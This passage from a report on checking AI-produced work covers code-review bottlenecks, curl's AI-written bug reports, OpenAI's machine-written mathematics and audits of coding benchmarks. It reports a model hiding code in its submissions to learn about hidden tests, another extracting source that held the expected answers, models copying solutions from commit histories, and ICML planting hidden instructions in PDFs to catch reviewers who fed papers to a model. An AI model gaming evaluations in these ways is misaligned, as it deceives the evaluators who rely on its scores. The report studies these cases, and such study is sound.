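If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24% to about 1.24. Unlimited A would raise it only to 1.26. If H also rises by a tenth, with A still at 2.8, output reaches about 1.36. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the result is close to the measured rise in releases.

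A doubling of merged pull requests at one company is compatible with 13.7% more completed tasks at a typical company and 30% more releases among developers on GitHub, because the three studies count different things. He and colleagues counted merged pull requests, which come before a completed task or a release. The company they studied also had a mandate, more reviewers and a great deal of automatic review, which removed much of the limit that slowed the average company in Chen and Stratton's data. A target for pull requests also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, which raises the count without adding any software.

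The gains may be growing. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed tasks with data up to March 2026, but a borderline significant rise with data up to August. Better models, more practice or a different set of firms could each explain the change.

Some people doubt that review is the main obstacle. Octopus Deploy's *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI* argues that if finished changes pile up after review, neither coding nor review is holding up delivery. It says that only 8% of teams release each change separately, while the rest release changes in batches. Octopus Deploy sells release software, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the objection to using releases as a measure of review is fair. The objection applies less to Chen and Stratton, who found longer waits in review itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers,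 and won’t* makes a broader point, that AI speeds up carrying out a task but helps much less with deciding what to build and delivering it. If a team has run out of well-defined tasks, even instant review would not help it complete more.

Automatic checks can also delay software development. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code, analysed 28 million runs. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team. It also reports that the share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, a five-year low.

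### METR's trials of experienced developers

These studies compare people who chose when to start using AI. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this self-selection by running a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

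Checking was part of the reason. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often read and tried code that they then threw away. They also knew their projects well, so they could do the work quickly by hand, and a model's lack of background knowledge mattered more. In the cost formula, H was small and p was low. The result comes from 16 people using the models of early 2025 and is now mostly of historical interest.

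METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but had trouble measuring the benefit of AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI drop out, the measured benefit is too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to define the time they spent on any one task.

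In the raw results, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, though it calls its data very weak evidence for how much more.

In May 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. There is reason to be cautious about these answers, because participants in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect.

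### Code written by AI at the companies that make it

The share of code that a model writes is an even worse measure of speed. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand. A year later its useful output is the same, but a model writes 900 of the lines and the engineers use the time this saves to review them. The model's share is 90%, and the team is no faster. If the model writes 9,000 lines to do the same job as those 900, its share is higher and the team may be slower.

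Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code, but the effect on the company's progress may be much smaller, as its own documents suggest. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic said that the staff it surveyed put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. It also estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of its progress. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't provide. The fourfold figure is also self-reported, in this case by the company's own employees.

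### Review in open-source projects

In open-source projects, review of agents' work seems to be thinner and faster than in companies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. It also found that developers who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get a review but merged faster in every month studied. The share of agents' pull requests without any review fell steadily over the period. Some reviews take place outside GitHub, so these figures may overstate the lack of review.

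Code review also depends on the type of agent and the kind of work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of five agents received more comments per pull request than people did, although all five had their work merged faster on average. The exception was OpenAI's Codex, which may get simpler and better-defined tasks.

Company data show the opposite. In LinearB's data on 253 organisations, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, against 92% of people's, and the weakest merged only 37% of agents'. ETN notes that often nobody is clearly responsible for getting an agent's change reviewed. GitHub's own report, however, gave agents a slightly higher merge rate than people. Much of the difference is probably because GitHub hosts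 a vast number of projects with one developer, who can merge an agent's work without asking anyone.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by another person, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, because much of it came from a small number of prolific contributors. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, including on code with no sign of AI. This could mean that they are reading all code less closely, or that they now make some of their comments elsewhere.

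### When the recipient is unpaid

A company pays both the developer who uses an agent and the colleague who reviews the result, so it has some reason to balance the time each spends. In an open-source project, a stranger can spend five minutes and a few cents on a contribution, and an unpaid volunteer may need an hour to find out that it is useless. Because the stranger doesn't spend that hour, sending a contribution that has little chance of being right can still be worthwhile for someone who wants credit or a reward.

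Some projects have reported more low-quality submissions of this kind, which take up their core developers' time, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. One response is to accept fewer submissions. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay, describes a project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the maintainers but also turns away newcomers with good ideas, and open-source projects get their future maintainers from such newcomers.

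Security reports are harder to turn away, because ignoring a real one could expose users to attack. curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, is the best-known case. Billions of devices contain it, and a small group led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid more than $100,000 in total to people who reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

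In 2025 the project received a growing number of AI-written reports. They were long and confidently worded, but often described flaws in code that did not exist or attacks that could not work. Stenberg said that more than 15% of reports had previously identified real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to a few hours. If a typical report takes three person-hours, the fall from 15% to 5% raises the time needed to find one real vulnerability from 20 person-hours to 60.

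curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg's aim was to remove the reason for sending poor ones, and the project continued to accept reports without a reward. The decision changes the sender's calculation and leaves the cost of checking as it was. It could also put off skilled researchers who want payment for their work, though some people report flaws without expecting any.

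Stenberg has never objected to AI tools as such. In September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a long list of possible faults found with AI-based code analysers, which led to about 50 fixes. Rogers had picked through the results before sending them, so he did much of the checking himself. By April 2026 Stenberg was saying that poor reports had largely stopped and the share of reports that proved real had recovered, but that the team was struggling with the number of good ones.

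### From found flaws to fixed ones

By the spring of 2026, models could find security flaws faster than people could confirm and repair them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting these flaws. Anthropic said then that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

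In May the company published figures from scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. They show how the number shrinks at each stage:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security specialists | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
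| Patched | 75 |

Specialists had assessed only 28% of the model's findings. About 91% of those were real flaws, so false alarms were not the main obstacle. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, though that share should have risen since, because many of the reports were recent. Still, most of the delay comes from the work people have to do. A specialist has to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. A maintainer then has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it, and users have to install it.

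The model's accuracy also depends on the code it examines. When Mythos scanned curl, it reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and classified the rest as ordinary bugs or false alarms. People and other tools had already searched curl's code for years, so few flaws remained and a larger share of the model's reports were wrong, as the base-rate calculation predicts.

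If models also wrote the repairs, one stage would be shorter, but maintainers would then have to review them. A wrong patch to a security flaw is particularly harmful because publishing it shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe.

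## Expert reading of AI-written mathematics and papers

Mathematicians faced a similar backlog in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, sorted into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a family contains a main result and sometimes its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

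OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, under which every relevant zero has real part 1/2.

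The repository has Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that about half the results were released without full verification. The second figure may be rounded, or it may count checks other than Lean. Either way, several hundred proofs depend on human readers.

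### Three withdrawals and 14 revisions

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation.

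Accounts differ on who found the error. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI said an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, its audit took only a day to find an invalid proof and could have done so before publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

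The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but they are only the ones in which someone found faults within the first day. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. It also cited an article in The Conversation saying that some of the corrections dealt with flaws that had invalidated a manuscript's conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A low count after seven weeks could mean that the proofs are sound, or that few people have read them closely.

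### What the readers found

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the roughly 40 pages of abstracts was overwhelming.

Several readers could not follow the text. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*.

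Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known claims. Its response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is weak evidence against the result, because model judges tend to mark down work by stronger models.

Other readers were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, and Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he rated it above the Navier–Stokes proof.

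### How much reading the release requires

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, has ten results and, according to Scientific American, nearly 250 pages, or about 25 pages per result. The estimates below use this as a rough average length for the October manuscripts, and assume that one expert reads each manuscript and takes an hour to check a page. The hour is a guess, and the actual time could be much shorter or longer depending on how clearly a page is written.

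| What experts read | Manuscripts | Hours | Working years (1,800 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 719 | about 18,000 | 10 |
| Those without a Lean proof | about 420 | about 10,500 | 6 |
| The relevant ones among those, at Buzzard's rate of 7 in 30 | about 100 | about 2,500 | 1.4 |

The last row assumes that the other fields resemble number theory and that someone has already picked out the relevant manuscripts. All three rows exclude the work of comparing each Lean statement with the claim it is supposed to prove.

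If the three-hour average applies to each of the 722 manuscripts, producing them took about 2,200 hours of thinking, and reading them all would take about eight times as long. That is still a small total for the whole profession. More than 8,000 people signed a joint statement criticising OpenAI's handling of the Navier–Stokes proof, and an equal share of the reading would take each of them just over two hours.

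The work can't be shared that evenly, because few people know enough about any one problem to referee a proof. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts alone would take 750 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Even his seven relevant ones would take more than four weeks. Experts also get little credit for this reading, since refereeing somebody else's theorem counts for much less in a career than proving a new one.

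### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's output for two, Hindustan Times reports. One is a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space an infinitely thin needle can sweep out as it rotates. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI did not release the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory.

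Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations define a consistent theory without approximations. The Millennium Prize problem on this subject asks for a proof that the theory exists and a proof that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence proof.

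OpenAI announced that the model produced the written proof on 9 September and that the Lean formalisation was complete on 16 October (quoted in Woit, 2026, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*). Woit is a mathematician at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of hype in theoretical physics. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) names them as David Gross (a Nobel laureate, who led the group), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before its release.

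On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied after checking that the theorem in the Lean code corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members published the code, about a million lines, but not the 1,147 pages, which they said they did not claim to fully understand. At a page an hour, one person would need about 29 weeks of full-time work to read those pages. The committee finished 15 days after the announcement because it could rely on Lean to check the steps of the proof and examine only the theorem's statement.

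The committee published the pages later in November, after complaints about the secrecy, along with incomplete assessments of further claims about other theories. It argued that it had a responsibility to check an unsolicited claim before distributing it. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the delay only stopped outsiders from challenging it. His objection seems right for the period after 10 November. He reports that other groups used AI agents to write their own explanations within hours of the code's release, so holding back the original text no longer protected anyone from an error.

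A dispute remains over what the theorem means. Mathematicians try to construct the theory by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points and then making the grid finer. A compactness argument shows that the results stay within bounds, so at least some sequence of finer grids settles on a limit. The argument does not show that every sequence settles on the same limit, or that the limit has the properties physicists need. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays within bounds, but its odd-numbered terms settle on 0 and its even-numbered terms on 1.

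The official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of this kind unless they also establish properties of the limit. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind and doesn't solve even half of the prize problem. Mint reports that the committee judged the model to have completed the first part, and that Witten considers the proof a very important milestone. The committee is unlikely to have overlooked the exclusion, since Jaffe is a member. Checking the proof in Lean cannot resolve the disagreement, because both sides can accept the theorem and still disagree about whether it is the one the problem asked for.

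### Knowing that a result is true and understanding it

The first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Algebra proves this, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A picture also shows why, with each odd number drawn as an L-shaped strip of dots that extends a square by one row and one column. Both arguments establish the fact, but someone who has seen the picture can try the same idea on cubes or triangles.

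Computer scientists have proved many results of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no fast algorithm exists for this task". If the disproof of the hypothesis is right, these results no longer give a reason to think that fast algorithms don't exist, and people can learn this without reading the disproof. To find out which tasks now have faster algorithms, they will probably have to study how the disproof works.

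Twenty-five leading mathematicians wrote in an open letter in September that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They warned that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also argued that AI-conceived ideas need mathematicians who are willing to develop them and fit them into the rest of mathematics.

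In a passage that Willison quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao worries that even a rumour about someone's project can set off a huge AI effort that solves the problem before the project reaches its full potential. Researchers may then stop sharing promising directions. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Whether or not the accusation is true, the suspicion gives people a reason to keep quiet.

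OpenAI says it wants to enable further advances in mathematics. It describes the October manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand them. Its best evidence that understanding can follow is its May disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which it says has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. Mathematicians who welcome the results could add that spending months studying a result is safer when it is known to be true. Even Woit accepts this for mathematics. He says a Lean proof of something important shows that the paper contains something worth digging out.

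The conflict between establishing truth and gaining understanding is therefore mainly over people's time. A Lean proof can remove the risk that a reader spends a month on a false theorem, but the reader still needs the month to understand a true one. Whether the release helps mathematics depends largely on whether enough experts want to spend that time on a machine's problems instead of their own. The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body with about 750 members, urges them not to. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association rejected the claim that the release advances the subject and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

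### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI approached several mathematicians in September about an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine members, including Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, and has no power over any company. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

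The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before OpenAI's release. When a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. Most of its advice concerns papers that nobody understands yet. OpenAI said it followed the guidelines, but its record is mixed:

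| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Continued with unreleased models |
| Cite related work and write in the style of a normal paper | Promised better citations and exposition next time |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with earlier versions kept public |
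| Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave average computing use, and reasoning summaries for 10 of 372 families, but no name or prompts |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the total of about 4,000 problems |
| Fund human understanding, with existing non-profits deciding who gets the money | Promised workshops and conferences, without dates |

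Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* confirms that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland says people should treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company is still considering alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. For Yang–Mills, AGMAI called for the details to be released immediately, and the full text came out about a month later.

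Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the proofs that have no Lean check. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If OpenAI's screening passed every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones, 74 wrong proofs would get through, and about a fifth of the published proofs would be wrong. If the model had instead given up on 3,000 of the 3,700, only 14 wrong proofs would get through, less than 5% of those published. Readers can't tell from the total of 4,000 which case is closer to the truth.

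### Peer review beyond the big releases

Most AI-assisted papers reach referees without publicity. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of this rise may reflect greater openness about using AI. In June a working group of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which asks authors to disclose their use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. The declaration also warns that models produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts reviewers under growing pressure.

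There is better evidence that language models increase the number of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues compared researchers' output before and after they appeared to start writing with a model. Output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints in biology and the social sciences. The study infers model use from the wording of abstracts, so it can't show how much of the increase came from faster writing and how much from people who turned to a model because they already had more to publish.

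Submissions to machine-learning conferences have also grown quickly. ICLR, one of the largest, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 the year before. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews of those papers were written entirely by a model. In a 2025 survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, just over half said they had used AI when reviewing. That includes people who only asked a model to improve their wording, so the result is compatible with Pangram's estimate.

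Reviews written with a language model save the reviewer's time but may add little checking. Editors could get a model's opinion directly for very little money, and they ask a person because that person might notice something the model missed. If several reviewers use the same model, an editor may mistake their agreement for independent support.

In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because models had made such papers easy to produce in bulk. This shifts the screening from arXiv's volunteer moderators to journals and conferences, whose referees are also overloaded. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of models and held them responsible for the result. Disclosure is hard to enforce, since software that detects AI text makes mistakes and an honest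 author gains little by disclosing.

In 2026 ICML, another machine-learning conference, checked whether reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model kept to the agreement. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs for any model to put particular phrases in its review. They then rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the agreement. This method catches only people who give a model the whole file and don't notice the odd phrases, so more reviewers probably broke the agreement than were caught. It also doesn't show whether the reviews were any good.

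A trial at ICLR in 2025 looked at the quality of reviews. A language model read over 20,000 reviews and sent comments to randomly chosen reviewers, pointing out vague criticisms or questions that the paper already answered. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their reviews, which became longer. Reviewers still had to read the paper and decide what to change.

Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives because the value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting. It also recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, that subject experts guide the formal-proof libraries, and that publication formats make room for exposition. More credit for explaining proofs would give experts a reason to read them. The report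 predicts that many of its changes will increase the burden on faculty at first, and the same faculty are already refereeing a growing number of papers.

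## How the systems themselves are evaluated

To decide how closely to read a model's proof or patch, it helps to know how often the model gets such work right. Researchers estimate this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. The score can stand in for p, the cost formula's probability that an output is right. But someone has to check the answers to produce the score, so evaluators face the same checking problem as anyone else who uses a model's work.

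### What a long task requires

Each task in an agent benchmark needs a description, an environment for the agent to work in, a grader, and a human baseline that records how long skilled people take or how well they do. All four cost more to produce as tasks get longer.

Suppose the task is to find out why a web service slows down at night. For a one-hour version, the task's author can plant one fault in a small program. For a forty-hour version, the author has to build a realistic service with many interacting parts, keep it running while the agent works, and make sure that no old file contains the answer. The grader also has to accept every good solution, and a larger task usually has more of them.

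The cost of the baseline is the easiest to estimate. If three people attempt each task at $100 an hour, a one-hour task costs $300 and a forty-hour task costs $12,000, so thirty forty-hour tasks cost $360,000. Evaluators have to pay even the people who fail. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them would take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

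Running the tasks is slow too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs of each task, which should take about a day in total. The process actually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people check suspicious runs for cheating.

Evaluators also need tasks that the model fails. If it solves nearly every task, they learn only that its limit is beyond the hardest ones, and someone has to write harder tasks.

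### SWE-bench and its audits

SWE-bench, released in 2023, avoids most of these costs by reusing work that people have already done. It collects resolved issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) from 12 open-source Python projects, with the pull request that resolved each one. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass the older tests as well as the tests that came with the fix, which the model never sees.

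The best model solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench in 2023. Many of the problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 good ones. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability. The top score reached 80.9% by early 2026, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months.

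OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated the remaining failures. It took 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description never mentions | 49 | A test loads a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails |
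| Tests cover more than the description | 26 | The original pull request fixed three issues, and the description covers one |
| Other | 7 | |

If no model could pass these 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have had almost no room to improve. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

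OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns to see whether they remembered the problems. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact text of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but not how much that raised their scores.

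OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of these tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

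If 30% of the tasks were broken, solving all the others would give a score of only 70%, so at least ten of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of these tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete solutions, a fault the engineers reported more than twice as often as the agents did. Copying may also have contributed to the score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

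### Whether maintainers would merge the passing patches

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was good at finding false rejects because it examined problems that a model often failed. It would not have selected problems whose tests were too weak, since those look solved. METR (2026) looked for false accepts by asking four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review patches as they would in real life.

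The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged 68% of the human patches. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided the models' results by 0.68.

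The maintainers would have merged about a third to a half of the models' patches that passed the tests. After adjusting for the baseline, METR concludes that they would still not have merged roughly half. This adjustment is uncertain because the baseline comes from 47 patches, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Among newer models, a larger share of rejections concerned only code quality, though GPT-5 was weaker in this area than Anthropic's models. The gap between passing the tests and being accepted makes it slightly less surprising that METR earlier found AI slowed down experienced developers.

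METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one issue. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit might suggest, but OpenAI had concentrated on the problems that models failed most, and a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

The models had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't write mergeable code. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the share may be higher now.

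Cognition, which sells a coding agent, later built a benchmark around the same standard. Maintainers wrote the criteria, and the score reflects whether they would merge the change. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest subset, with 13.4%. Because those tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the figure doesn't represent the usual share of mergeable code.

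### Time horizons

The percentage of tasks a model completes is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR instead reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time skilled people take to do the task, and the model may finish much sooner.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

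p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. With a horizon of 8 hours and an illustrative β of 0.8, the curve predicts:

| Time the task takes people | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% |
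| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% |

On this curve, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 85 minutes or less, and 99% on tasks of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks would distort the result.

METR sets the scale using the times people take to finish the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of successful attempts, so if two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, it records 4 hours. The people it times average about five years of relevant experience but have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who knows the code would be faster.

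METR leaves failed attempts out of its human task times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler estimates that counting these attempts would raise time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. This is expected if the error multiplies every human time by the same factor, because all horizons then scale equally and their growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave its strongest people the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

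The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Growth in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

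Measurements become much less certain near the limit of the task suite. Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people at least eight hours, and fewer take more than 16.

### How cheating changes the result

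OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with its standard agent program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

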